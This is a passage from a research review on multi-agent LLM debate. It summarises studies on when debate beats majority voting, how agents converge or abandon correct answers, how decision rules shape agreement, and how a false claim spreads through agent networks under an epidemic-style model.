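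The researchers also ran a test closer to what the theorem describes. Using formal logic questions and a sparse topology, they fixed the state of a debate and ran the next round five times from that state. In six such comparisons, the agents' average accuracy changed by 0.5 to 2.3 percentage points.

### When a debate can beat the vote

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, prove that debate is more accurate than a vote over the first answers, under different assumptions. In their model, a question has several possible interpretations, which they call latent concepts, and each agent tries to infer the right one. It treats the other agents' texts as evidence and asks how likely each text would be under each interpretation. The main assumptions are:

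- The right interpretation produces the right answer more often than any other does, and the question itself fits it best.
- No agent completely rules out any interpretation at the start.
- Once the interpretation is given, the agents' texts are independent of one another.
- At least one of the first responses fits the right interpretation better than any wrong one.

Hu and colleagues call that last response a seed. Their first theorem is that agents who have read a seed are more likely to be right in the next round than agents who haven't. Their second is that, under all the assumptions, the debate's final accuracy is higher than the first vote's.

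The two groups reach different results because their agents use what they read differently. In the model by Choi and colleagues, agents count answers and give each the same weight. In the other model, a convincing derivation can outweigh several poor ones. Suppose an agent considers two interpretations equally likely and then reads three texts. One is a careful derivation that is ten times as likely under the right interpretation as under the wrong one. The other two are weak arguments, each twice as likely under the wrong interpretation. The odds become 10 × ½ × ½, or 2.5 to 1 in favour of the right interpretation, although a vote would have gone two to one against it. If the good derivation is only twice as likely under the right interpretation, the odds are 2 to 1 against. A good derivation can therefore settle a debate only if the agents recognise how much better it is than the other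 arguments.

The independence assumption is the weakest part of the argument. It is plausible for first answers, but agents that have read each other's answers may repeat the same mistaken reasoning. An agent that counts three repetitions as three pieces of evidence makes the same error as the agents that counted one inspection report three times. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that copying or shared biases can violate the assumption.

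Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, regard the two theories as compatible. In their view, debate is neutral when the agents are interchangeable and corrective when one of them contributes something especially informative. This also fits the finding by Du and colleagues that debate lost accuracy when agents saw only each other's answers, since without the reasoning they can do little except count those answers.

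Hu and colleagues had seven agents debate for up to ten rounds on six benchmarks, most of which ask a model to judge other texts or answers. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash and several open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Debate scored higher than the vote in 15 of 22 comparisons, lower in six and the same in one, but only two of the 15 leads were larger than the standard error of the vote's score. Results also varied by model. With Gemini, debate beat the vote on all six benchmarks, and the largest gain was from 77.8% to 81.8% on LLMBar, which tests whether a model can judge if an answer follows its instructions. With Llama3.1-8B, debate scored 74.0% on BIG-Bench, a set of reasoning tasks, compared with 81.8% for the vote.

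The votes in these debates also quickly stopped being independent. On JudgeBench, one of the six benchmarks, the number of correct agents per question varied widely at first, but after two revisions most teams had either no correct agents or seven.

### Critique that favours the right answer

An agent can do more than count answers if it checks the arguments. Liu and colleagues add this to the belief model. In each round, the agent adds the usual weight for every answer it reads, plus some weight from its own critique of the arguments. The critique is useful if it gives the right answer a larger share of this extra weight than the agent's current belief would. With δ for the surplus, the expected belief rises in each round by

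δ / (total weight after the round).

The agent from the earlier example, with weights of 3 to 2, reads five answers and adds one unit of weight from its critique. On average, 0.8 of that unit goes to the right answer. If the unit were split according to the agent's belief of 0.6, the right answer would get 0.6, so δ is 0.2. The total weight after the round is 5 + 5 + 1 = 11, and the expected belief rises by 0.2/11, from 0.6 to about 0.618.

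If δ stays at 0.2, the next rounds add 0.2/17, 0.2/23 and so on, because the total weight grows by 6 each round. The first five revisions raise the expected belief by 5 percentage points, to 0.651, and the next five raise it by only 2, to 0.671. Over many rounds, the total gain grows like the logarithm of the number of rounds. Meanwhile, the agents' answers become more alike, which reduces the effective number of voters. Liu and colleagues use these two effects to explain why accuracy often rises for a round or so and then declines.

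Their experiments suggest that small models need training to critique well. The baseline models were trained to solve maths problems alone, with rewards for correct answers. The researchers trained other copies both to do this and to give a final answer after reading two of their own conflicting solutions. In each test, five agents answered problems from four maths benchmarks, including the American competition AIME, and revised their answers once. The table gives the average percentage correct.

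| Model | Usual training: vote | After one revision | Debate training: vote | After one revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8 | 33.6 | 34.1 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8 | 52.9 | 54.2 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2 | 53.6 | 56.7 | 61.6 |

With the usual training, a revision changed the average by less than one percentage point. After debate training, a revision raised the average by 1.7 to 4.9 points, and the vote over first answers also improved.

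Choi and colleagues tested how much accuracy a debate loses when agents abandon correct answers. When they used the answer key to lock in any correct answer as soon as an agent gave it, Qwen's average accuracy after five revisions was 82.9%, compared with 70.5% in an ordinary debate. Real applications have no answer key, so the researchers also tried using the majority answer as a substitute. In one version, an agent kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority, and in another, it adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both versions raised accuracy after two revisions to about 76%, just below the plain vote's 76.9%.

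### Confidence and varied starting answers

Agents could also give more weight to answers from confident agents, if confidence is a good guide to accuracy. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the expected belief in the right answer then rises. In the running example, if each right answer adds a weight of 0.8 and each wrong one adds 0.5, one round raises the expected belief from 0.60 to about 0.64.

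Language models often express high confidence in wrong answers, so Zhu and colleagues first trained Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to give more accurate confidence scores from 0 to 10 and to use other agents' scores. Five agents each answered a question and then revised their answers four times. Debates with confidence scores were more accurate than the vote on all eight test sets for Qwen and on seven for Llama. Many of the gains were small, such as 90.8% to 91.0% for Qwen on GSM8K, but Qwen rose from 88.0% to 91.1% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions left out of the training. The vote seems to come from the untrained model, so training may account for part of the difference.

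The same study tested whether debate works better when the agents start with different answers. For each question, the researchers drew ten answers and picked five, including as many different answers as possible. This raised the share of Qwen's debates with at least one correct starting answer from 79% to 91%, and Llama's from 74% to 90%. Qwen's debates then beat the vote on six of the eight test sets, and Llama's on five. However, the method requires twice as many first answers, and it discards information about how often the model gave each answer, which a vote uses.

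The number of different starting answers only weakly predicted the gain from debate. Across 26,624 questions, the correlation was 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama, and even the larger figure corresponds to about half a percent of the variation in the gain. The pattern was clearer across subjects, as both the variety of starting answers and the gain from debate tended to be greater where the model scored poorly. In ordinary debates, both models beat the vote on formal logic and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but did worse than the vote on GSM8K.

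A debate between two different models can also improve accuracy over using one model alone. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), a single exchange of feedback raised accuracy by 7.05% on average, and the debating agents beat the single models in 19 of 21 settings. Part of the benefit may come from taking a second look, because both debating agents did better than models that reviewed their own answers without a partner in only 9 of the 21 settings.

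### More rounds or more agents

*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of debate on 13 datasets, using up to 500 questions from each. The table gives average percentages for the seven text datasets. The debate follows Du and colleagues' procedure, with three agents and two rounds.

| Model | One agent | Vote of five | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 51.0 | 52.6 | 53.9 |
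| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2 | 59.5 | 60.0 |
| InternLM3-8B | 60.3 | 61.5 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.3 | 66.0 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.2 | 68.2 | 68.7 |

Unlike in the tests by Choi and colleagues, debate did slightly better than the vote for four of the five models, but by at most 1.3 percentage points. On the six datasets with images, it led by 2 to 5 points. That comparison is less fair, because the agents in the vote reasoned step by step, which made some image tasks harder. On questions about medical images, for example, one Qwen model scored 45% when it answered directly and 26% when it reasoned first.

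Telling agents to disagree worked poorly. In one method, one agent argues for an answer and another must argue against it. With Llama3.1-8B, this method averaged 38.2% on the text datasets, compared with 51.0% for a single agent. The gap was smaller with the stronger Qwen2.5-14B, where the method averaged 63.6% and a single agent 65.3%. An agent that must object will do so even when the answer is right, so its objection carries little information. Mixing different models in one team didn't help much either. On three text datasets, mixed teams scored 72.9%, the same as a team using only the best model.

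Li, Duan and colleagues also varied the number of rounds and agents. Accuracy levelled off or fluctuated as rounds were added, and on MATH, a set of competition problems, it fell slightly after the first few. Adding agents seemed to help. Going from two agents to six raised Llama3.1-8B from 53.4% to 56.6% on MATH and a Qwen model from 66.6% to 70.2% on maths problems with pictures. However, four agents scored no better than two on MATH, and a score on a sample of 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 points. Still, the overall gains fit the voting arithmetic, since each added agent contributes a fresh first answer, whereas extra rounds mostly rework old ones.

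The researchers then examined 100 failed debates. In 65, the agents mainly reinforced one another's mistakes. In another 17, the right answer came up during the debate but the final step failed to select it.

Other studies also find that accuracy peaks early, though the exact round varies. In the longer debates run by Liu and colleagues, accuracy rose in the first rounds and then fell on three of the four maths benchmarks. GPT-4 agents tested by Choi and colleagues scored highest on common-sense questions after one revision, with 87.9% against 87.2% for the vote. On three other tasks, no number of revisions beat the vote. The main exception is the 2023 arithmetic test by Du and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 kept improving through all four rounds (three revisions).

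### How far the small-model results carry over

Most of these experiments used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which are far less capable than the leading models of late 2026. The few tests on larger models gave similar results. With Qwen2.5-32B, Choi and colleagues measured 94.3% accuracy on GSM8K for voting and 94.0% for a debate with two revisions. Their three GPT-4 agents scored 99.7% on arithmetic by voting and 98.7% after either one or two revisions. But these tests are so easy that a debate has almost nothing to correct, which makes them weak evidence about harder questions.

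The voting arithmetic and the martingale proof apply to models of any size, as long as their assumptions hold. A more capable model could break the assumption that agents merely count answers, because it may be better at recognising a sound argument. Gemini's steady gains in the tests by Hu and colleagues fit this explanation, although the larger Qwen model showed no such gain on GSM8K. Debate can also add little when copies of one model already agree. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, five ordinary responses from Qwen-2.5-7B contained only 1.45 different answers on average. A stronger model whose copies agree even more often would benefit from debate mainly on the questions that are still hard for it.

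## How discussion produces agreement, and what is lost

Agents that read one another's answers nearly always end up agreeing. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), between 94% and 99% of teams were unanimous after twelve rounds of debate, compared with about 36% of teams whose agents reconsidered their answers alone. The accuracy of the majority answer rose only slightly, from 88.0% to 89.2% for teams that ran a Qwen model, and unanimous wrong answers became more common. Most of the agreement therefore did not come from agents correcting mistakes.

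### How answers become alike

A language model continues the text in front of it, so an agent that has read its partners' complete solutions often adjusts one of them instead of trying a new approach. If several agents do this in the same round, the team has fewer different solutions to compare in later rounds, and the agents mostly read variations on their own answers.

Agents may also drift towards the same answer without communicating. Fadel et al. (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, separate this drift from the effect of discussion by running the same agents alone for the same number of rounds.

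Requests for advice seem to speed up agreement. Knop, Hendriks and Sturm (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration*, found that when an agent asked its peers for opinions, this led to rapid agreement without the critical discussion that human groups usually have first.

A result from statistics shows when this loss of variety matters. If a team averages its members' estimates, then

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − variance of their estimates.

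Suppose the true value is 100 and two agents estimate 90 and 130. Their squared errors are 100 and 900, which average 500, and the variance of their estimates is 400. The team's average estimate of 110 has a squared error of 100. If both agents move to 110, the variance falls to zero but the team's squared error stays at 100. If the first agent adopts its partner's 130, the team's squared error rises to 900. Whether agreement does harm depends on which answer the agents settle on.

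Variety is valuable in itself when the task is to produce ideas. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), debate improved the quality of the texts but made the agents' responses more alike each round. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) attributes a similar loss of variety in idea generation more to which agents read each other's responses than to the characters they play.

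### Same-model and mixed teams on optimisation problems

Teams that combine different models have the most variety to lose. Ann, Liu and Tan (2026), in *The Interaction Tax*, tested this on 11 optimisation problems, such as packing circles into a square, planning a short route through 50 cities and designing a drug-like molecule. A program scored every solution, and the main scale ran from 0 (a trivial solution) to 1 (the best known). The agents ran Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and every procedure had the same limits, including 200,000 tokens and ten minutes per run.

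Claude was best at packing circles, GPT-4o at a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Gemini at finding sets of numbers whose differences cover every remainder for a given divisor. The table shows the average change in score over eight tasks when the same agents interacted instead of working independently.

| Procedure | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: each agent revises the previous solution | +0.051 | −0.024 |
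| Review: agents solve, criticise and repair in turn | +0.044 | −0.035 |
| Debate: two agents propose and criticise, a final call merges | +0.012 | −0.078 |
| Divided work: a planner assigns parts of the problem | −0.163 | −0.145 |
| Independent proposals, which a final call combines | +0.012 | +0.016 |

Chain, review and debate helped same-model teams slightly and hurt mixed teams. Ann and colleagues call the loss in mixed teams the interaction tax. Independent proposals avoided it because no proposer saw another's solution. The comparison somewhat disadvantages mixed teams, because three different models working separately already cover more possibilities than three copies of one model. On average, no team procedure beat the best single-agent method.

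The study cites a drop in the average distance between solutions, from 0.315 to 0.229, as evidence that the agents converged. But in the supplement, these figures describe mixed teams with independent proposals, before and after the final call combined them. The supplement reports a distance of 0.312 for debate, almost the same as the starting value, so this measure provides no evidence of convergence through conversation.

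Better evidence comes from how much the solution changed between steps of a debate. On the number-set problem, the distance between consecutive solutions in mixed debates fell from 0.956 to 0.479 once the agents had read each other's full solutions. In same-model debates, it fell only from 0.950 to 0.891. The mixed teams' error score improved from 889 to 72 after the agents exchanged criticism, then worsened to 274 after they exchanged full solutions. The same-model teams' score improved at both steps, from 436 to 132 to 66.

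The averages depend heavily on a few tasks. For debate, the number-set problem accounts for almost two-thirds of the difference between same-model and mixed teams. Circle packing pulled both kinds of team down, by 0.52 and 0.60. For the chain and review procedures, most of the difference comes from the Erdős problem, where GPT-4o returned the same trivial function in every run and scored 0.710. The other two models averaged below 0.15, so mixed teams did well there mainly because they included GPT-4o.

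Ann and colleagues also measured the benefit of mixing models directly, on three tasks with ten runs per condition. Mixed teams scored 0.188 higher than same-model teams, but only 0.014 higher when the Erdős problem is excluded. The main comparison had five runs per condition, and every procedure scored zero on two of its eight tasks. The results make it plausible that reading full solutions can keep a mixed team from benefiting from its variety, but the size of the loss on other problems is uncertain.

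### Criticism that repairs a solution

Criticism had opposite effects on two other problems with strict rules for a valid solution. In the knapsack problem, the agents choose from 50 items to maximize their total value without exceeding a weight limit. In 3AP-Free, they look for the largest set of numbers from 1 to 100 that contains no three evenly spaced numbers, such as 4, 7 and 10.

| Valid solutions after debate | Same model | Different models |
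|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3AP-Free | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Ann and colleagues attribute the contrast to how easily a critic can find the fault. A critic can detect an overfull knapsack by adding up the weights, and removing an item fixes it. In 3AP-Free, the critic has to spot a forbidden triple, and the numbers from 1 to 100 contain 2,450 of them.

Another of their results fits this explanation poorly. When Gemini agents reviewed and repaired each other's solutions, 47% of knapsack solutions and 73% of 3AP-Free solutions were valid, while picking the best of eight independent attempts produced no valid solutions to either problem. So Gemini could often repair the fault that was supposedly harder to find. Mixed debates must have failed on 3AP-Free partly for another reason, perhaps because of how the agents combined their solutions.

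Criticism was riskier when there was no clear rule to check. On the Erdős problem and a problem about polynomials, the first round of criticism made the solution worse in 17 of 30 runs.

### Correct agents that change their answers

Wynn and colleagues found that debate often made teams less accurate on questions with a single right answer. They formed ten combinations of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and gave each team 100 questions from each of three test sets, repeated five times. After two revisions, teams were less accurate than a vote over their first answers in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions. The largest loss was on MMLU, where the accuracy of a team of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. The largest gain was also on MMLU, where a team with one agent of each model improved from 57.8% to 63.4%.

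Whether a revision helps depends on three numbers. Let p be the share of answers that are correct beforehand, a the chance that an agent abandons a correct answer, and b the chance that it corrects a wrong one. The share of correct answers then changes by

(1 − p)b − pa.

If 80% of answers are correct before discussion, accuracy rises only if agents are more than four times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a correct one, because there are four times as many correct answers to lose. Weak teams lost accuracy too. Three Mistral agents dropped from 33.6% to 24.4% on MMLU, about what random guessing would score on its four-option questions. Since only about a third of their answers were correct at the start, a drop that large means they were at least 2.7 times as likely to abandon a right answer as to correct a wrong one.

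Agents abandoned correct answers most often when no other agent agreed with them. Wynn and colleagues tried to counter this by telling the agents they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise their payoff. The agents still abandoned correct answers about as often, and in many cases more often.

Looking at the question a second time can also change an agent's answer, so comparing discussion with a vote doesn't isolate the effect of the other agents. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) controlled for this by also having agents correct their own work in isolation. It tested teams of ten identical agents over three rounds on hard maths and exam questions, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Debating agents adopted the majority answer up to 85.5% of the time. The isolated agents were at least as accurate as the debating agents in every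 configuration.

### Teams that dilute their best member

A team with one well-informed member could do well by following that member. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams do this. Four agents discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted. In one task, taken from research on human groups, they ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. The error was the number of places each item was from its position in NASA's ranking, added up over all 15 items.

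One agent, the expert, received NASA's reasoning. The others were told which agent it was and instructed to start from its ranking and avoid compromise. The expert alone had an average error of 15.0, while the team's was 25.4. When all four agents received the expert information, the team's error was 16.2. Discussion itself therefore added little error, and the loss came from the three uninformed members.

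The transcripts contain many compromises. In one, the expert declined to move a heating unit up the ranking, because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the moon and spacesuits regulate their own temperature. Another agent acknowledged the argument but still proposed moving the heater up to eighth place. Teams that compromised more had larger errors relative to the expert, with a correlation of 0.55 on this task and 0.69 on choosing a student president. Larger teams also fell further behind the expert. Because teams averaged their members' views, however, an agent instructed to sabotage the ranking did little harm.

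Pappu and colleagues also formed teams of different models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and gave them 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. In their headline result, the teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below an ideal that picks a correct member whenever there is one, which no real team could do reliably. The teams trailed the best single model by at most 2 percentage points on four benchmarks and by 10.5 points on the competition problems of MATH-500. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the gap to the ideal was 41.1%, the team scored 28%, the best single model 29% and the ideal 47.5%.

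Naming the most expert member for each question raised the team's score on that exam to 36%. With this help, teams beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, though choosing the expert required knowing how well each model had done on the question. The evidence that teams hold experts back is therefore much stronger for the ranking tasks than for the benchmarks.

### The advantage of speaking first

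In Du and colleagues' debate, all agents answer before reading each other's answers, but in many systems they speak in sequence, so only the first speaker answers independently. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, measured the effect with teams of one stronger agent and two copies of a weaker one, using ten pairs of models and about 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. The agents spoke in a fixed order for four rounds and decided by majority vote.

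Xu and colleagues measured influence on questions where the two models disagreed when asked separately and the team then chose one of their answers. The team chose the stronger agent's answer 79.8% of the time when that agent spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. Accuracy was 68.8% with the stronger agent first and 66.4% with it last.

Instructing the stronger agent to be less agreeable recovered part of the loss. When it spoke last with this instruction, its influence rose by 9.6 percentage points and the team's accuracy by 1.6. Making the weaker agents more agreeable as well gave the stronger agent still more influence, but accuracy dropped from 68.1% to 67.2%, evidently because some of the weaker agents' corrections were useful.

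### How much agreement the decision rule demands

The decision rule determines how much agreement a team needs before it can stop. Suppose each agent independently accepts the current proposal with probability 0.7 in every round. In a team of three, all members accept with probability 0.7³, or 0.343, so unanimity takes about 2.9 rounds (1/0.343) on average. At least two of the three accept with probability 0.784, so a majority takes about 1.3 rounds. With five agents, unanimity takes about 5.9 rounds on average and a majority about 1.2.

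Language models reach unanimity faster than this when they speak in sequence, because later speakers often accept the first draft. In *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, Kaesberg (2024) ran teams of three Llama 3 agents. One agent proposed an answer, and the others in turn agreed or suggested changes. On MMLU, 59.5% of teams with the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model were unanimous in the first round. Teams with this model averaged 1.7 rounds under the unanimity rule and 1.3 when a majority was enough. Other teams talked for three rounds before they voted or a judge wrote the final answer. Teams with a judge never needed a further round, because the judge could write an answer even if the agents disagreed.

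The next table averages Kaesberg's scores over three knowledge tests (MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA) and three logic tests (reading comprehension, multi-step questions and murder mysteries). The two models have 8 and 70 billion parameters.

| Rule | Knowledge, 8B | Logic, 8B | Knowledge, 70B | Logic, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 40.2 | 43.5 | 58.3 | 65.4 |
| Majority agreement | 40.6 | 43.6 | 58.3 | 66.5 |
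| Simple vote after discussion | 38.6 | 56.6 | 59.2 | 70.0 |
| Judge after discussion | 38.3 | 56.7 | 57.7 | 70.9 |
| One agent, reasoning step by step | 38.4 | 46.3 | 60.7 | 71.0 |

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) recommends agreement rules for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning, based on its results with an 8B model. With a 70B model, the advantage of agreement rules on knowledge tests disappears, and voting's lead on logic tests shrinks. Much of that lead with the 8B model came from the murder mysteries, where the model had trouble following the instructions under the agreement rules. With the 70B model, a single agent did at least as well as every team on both kinds of test. The 70B results on a set of hard maths problems also go against the recommendation, with scores of 23.2% under majority agreement and 12.0% under voting.

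The clearest remaining difference was in reading comprehension, where the larger model scored 69.5 with a vote and 56.7 with unanimity. Some of these questions have no answer in the text, and the 8B model did better on those under the agreement rules. Requiring agreement probably stops some plausible but unsupported answers, but also rejects some correct ones.

Unanimity can also prevent a decision when the agents want different things. In *RoundTable* (Cho, Shu et al., 2024), three GPT-4o-mini agents, each preferring a different good, divided three goods among themselves over ten rounds. Under unanimity, the division stayed the same in 93% of rounds, and the group ended with 48% of the greatest possible total benefit, compared with 80% under majority rule. But unanimity gave the most equal division, because any agent could refuse a bad deal. Across the experiments, messages became 84% longer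 over time and increasingly repeated the previous round.

A rule can also fail by letting agents agree too easily. In the 8B tests on MMLU, one voting rule let agents approve as many answers as they liked. They tended to approve most of them, and 59% of the discussions ran to the fifth and last round, mostly because of ties.

### When moving towards others helps

A mistaken agent should change its mind when another agent is right. To find out how often this happens, *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) compares agents that reconsider alone with agents that see their peers' answers, with or without the reasoning behind them. When at least one peer was correct, changes towards a peer's answer did more good than harm.

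Discussion is most useful when the agents differ in ability. In the benchmark tests by Pappu and colleagues, a vote over independent answers averaged 55.0%, free discussion 60.8% and the debate procedure of Du and colleagues 62.2%. The best single models averaged 63.8%. Three weaker models can outvote a stronger one that is right, but during a discussion they can adopt its answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, discussion scored 28%, twice the 14% from voting.

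The teams that Xu and colleagues studied benefited from debate for the same reason. In a vote, two copies of the weaker model would usually give the same answer and outvote the stronger model, so accuracy was about 41%. Debate raised accuracy to at least 66%, compared with 62% for the stronger model alone.

These gains require the agent with the right answer to speak up. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) models this using the accuracy of a single agent and the rate at which agents withhold disagreement. If that rate is low enough, discussion can beat a vote even when the initial majority is wrong.

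Having agents answer independently first is the best-supported way to preserve useful disagreement. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several reasoning steps, Kaesberg and colleagues raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 percentage points by having every agent draft an answer before reading any others. The gain was 7.4 points when agents also saw only the previous round's solutions and all revised at once. Drafting independently removes the first speaker's advantage, since no agent has to react to a single opening proposal.

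Hiding the answers and sharing only the reasoning lowered accuracy by 6.4 points and made the final answers more alike. Du and colleagues had also found that performance fell when agents shared answers without reasoning. On ordinary questions, agents seem to need both each other's answers and each other's reasoning, once they have committed to an answer of their own.

Optimisation problems may call for sharing something other than complete solutions, which give other agents a design to copy. Ann and colleagues suggest sharing scores, short descriptions of methods, or the reasons an attempt failed, but didn't test these. For creative writing, *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* proposes giving each agent a different way of thinking and letting it read only the responses least like its own.

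Agents could also pass on the evidence behind their answers. *You All Need to Hear This* (2026) models a large jury whose members disclose evidence for the side they support. One side's disclosures can reverse the group's decision, and the other side's reply can reverse it again. The discussion ends when neither side has anything new to add, which happens within two rounds with high probability.

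## How an error spreads over rounds and links

Agents that read one another's messages usually end up agreeing, sometimes on an answer that began as one agent's mistake. Suppose one agent writes that a data file has moved when it hasn't. Each agent that reads this can repeat it, build on it, ignore it or correct it in its own message to others. How far the claim spreads depends on how readily agents adopt it, how often they later drop it, and who reads whom.

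*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes when one agent hands its work to another. The next agent can carry an error forward, correct it, or wrongly override a correct answer. Models that track a single false claim leave out this third outcome.

### Adoption and recovery

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe the spread of a false claim much as epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease. An agent has adopted the claim if its message states the claim or relies on it. Mentioning the claim only to reject it doesn't count. The model has two rates:

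- **Adoption rate β:** the chance that an agent adopts the claim in one round from one neighbour that holds it.
- **Recovery rate δ:** the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in one round.

With s(i, t) for the chance that agent i holds the claim in round t, the next round follows from

s(i, t + 1) = (1 − δ) × s(i, t) + (1 − s(i, t)) × [1 − product of (1 − β × s(j, t))],

where the product runs over every agent j that agent i reads. The first term covers agents that keep the claim, and the second covers agents that newly adopt it from at least one neighbour. With an adoption rate of 0.37, a reader adopts the claim 37% of the time if one neighbour holds it, 60% if two do and 84% if four do.

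Suppose three agents all read one another, the recovery rate is 0.025, and each agent has a 1% chance of holding the claim. While the claim is this rare, each agent's chance in the next round is close to (1 − 0.025) times its own present chance plus 0.37 times the chance of each of its two neighbours. That multiplies the error by

1 − 0.025 + 2 × 0.37 = 1.715.

The share of agents holding the claim grows from 1% to 1.7%, then 2.9%, then 4.9%. Growth slows later because fewer agents remain to adopt the claim. The share reaches about half the team after eight rounds and levels off near 96%. It would shrink from the start only if agents dropped the claim more than 74% of the time.

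In a real team of three, however, one agent with a false claim is already a third of the team. The full formula raises the average from 33% to 57% after one round and 75% after two, whereas multiplying by 1.715 each round would give 98% after two. Small teams spend hardly any time in the early phase that the growth factor describes.

### What the spectral radius measures

The 2 in this example is the graph's spectral radius, ρ(A), which is the largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the table A that records who reads whom. It is the factor by which the number of routes a message can take grows with each extra step. If every agent passes its message to two others, each step doubles the number of routes, so the radius is 2.

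In a star, a central agent exchanges messages with all the others, which don't read each other's messages. With four outer agents, a message at the centre can go to any of the four, but from there it can only return to the centre. The number of routes therefore quadruples every two steps, which again gives a radius of 2. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) notes that the radius can't exceed the largest number of neighbours any agent has.

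For any fixed graph, the early growth factor is 1 − δ + βρ(A), so a small error grows if

βρ(A) > δ.

*Epidemic Threshold of an SIS Model in Dynamic Switching Networks* (2015) gives the same factor for the spread of disease. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) defines the threshold by long-run behavior. An epidemic below it dies out exponentially over time, and one above it persists.

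In a one-way chain of five agents, a message can take at most four steps, so the radius is 0. The growth factor is then 1 − δ, and the condition predicts that an error will die out no matter how readily agents adopt it.

### Testing the condition

To estimate the two rates, Xie and colleagues ran teams of five agents for five rounds, 20 times per topology. They gave one agent a random, meaningless codeword and counted an agent as having adopted it if the agent's message contained the exact codeword. The table shows the fitted rates, the growth factors they imply, and the share of agents with the codeword at the end.

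| Topology | Spectral radius | Adoption | Recovery | Growth factor | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 2 | 0.670 | 0.000 | 2.34 | 100% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 4 | 0.370 | 0.025 | 2.46 | 98.2% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.920 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 92.0% |
| Chain with random backward links | 0 to 1.7 | 0.850 | 0.020 | 0.98 to 2.45 | 82.3% |

The codeword reached nearly every agent in the chain even though the chain's growth factor is below 1. With an adoption rate of 0.92, the codeword has a 72% chance (0.92⁴) of getting from the first agent to the fifth even if each agent tries to pass it on only once. The prediction that it will eventually disappear is correct but of little use for runs of five rounds, because at a recovery rate of 0.005 the first agent would take about 138 rounds to reach a 50% chance of having dropped it.

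The condition therefore indicates whether a small error would keep growing if the agents could keep passing it around forever. It doesn't predict what share of agents an error will reach in a short run. The last row also shows this limitation, because the codeword spread less widely there than in the plain chain, even though backward links can only raise the radius.

The close fit between the model and the data is also weaker evidence than it looks. Each fit uses two adjustable rates to match four points on a curve. Xie and colleagues intend the adoption rate to describe the agents and the graph to describe their exposure, but the fitted adoption rate ranges from 0.37 to 0.92 across topologies. A reader with four neighbours holding the codeword adopts it 84% of the time in the fully connected team, less often than a reader with one such neighbour in the chain. Perhaps each message has less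 influence when an agent reads several. The low recovery rates are weak evidence about real mistakes, because a meaningless codeword gives the agents nothing to correct.

The formula also assumes that the links stay the same. If agent 2 reads agent 1 in odd rounds and agent 1 reads agent 2 in even rounds, each round's graph is one-way and has radius 0, but the claim can still pass back and forth. With rates of 0.37 and 0.025, it grows by about 18% per round on average. The 2015 epidemic study handles changing links with a joint spectral radius, the fastest long-run growth rate that any sequence of the possible graphs can produce.

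### A plausible claim in six software frameworks

Xie and colleagues also tested a meaningful claim, an outdated notice that a data source had moved. They put it in the instructions of the first or central agent in teams of three or four agents, built with six common software frameworks. In five of the six, every agent adopted the claim. With LangChain, which was set up as a one-way chain, an average of 89.2% did. The claim spread one agent at a time in the chains, reached the workers in the stars once the central agent had adopted it, and spread within three steps where all agents shared one conversation. Reviewers on the teams didn't reliably stop it. The agents had little reason to doubt the notice, so these figures probably overstate how far an ordinary mistake would spread.

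In the two star-shaped frameworks, the result depended heavily on where the claim started:

| Framework | Claim starts with the central agent | Claim starts with a worker |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |

The model predicts a much smaller difference. In the early phase, an error that starts at the centre of a four-agent star grows to about 1.7 times the size of one that starts with a worker. The model uses one adoption rate for all links, so it can't represent a team whose workers follow the supervisor's instructions but whose supervisor often ignores the workers' claims. In LangGraph, the supervisor also chooses which worker acts next, so it may never call on the worker with the false claim.

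The later an error is corrected, the more rounds of the team's work contain it. When the intervention came at step 2, the team had produced an average of 1.0 rounds containing the error, compared with 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. A later correction must therefore undo more work, though these counts don't show whether agents are also less willing to accept it.

### More links bring more opinions and more exposure

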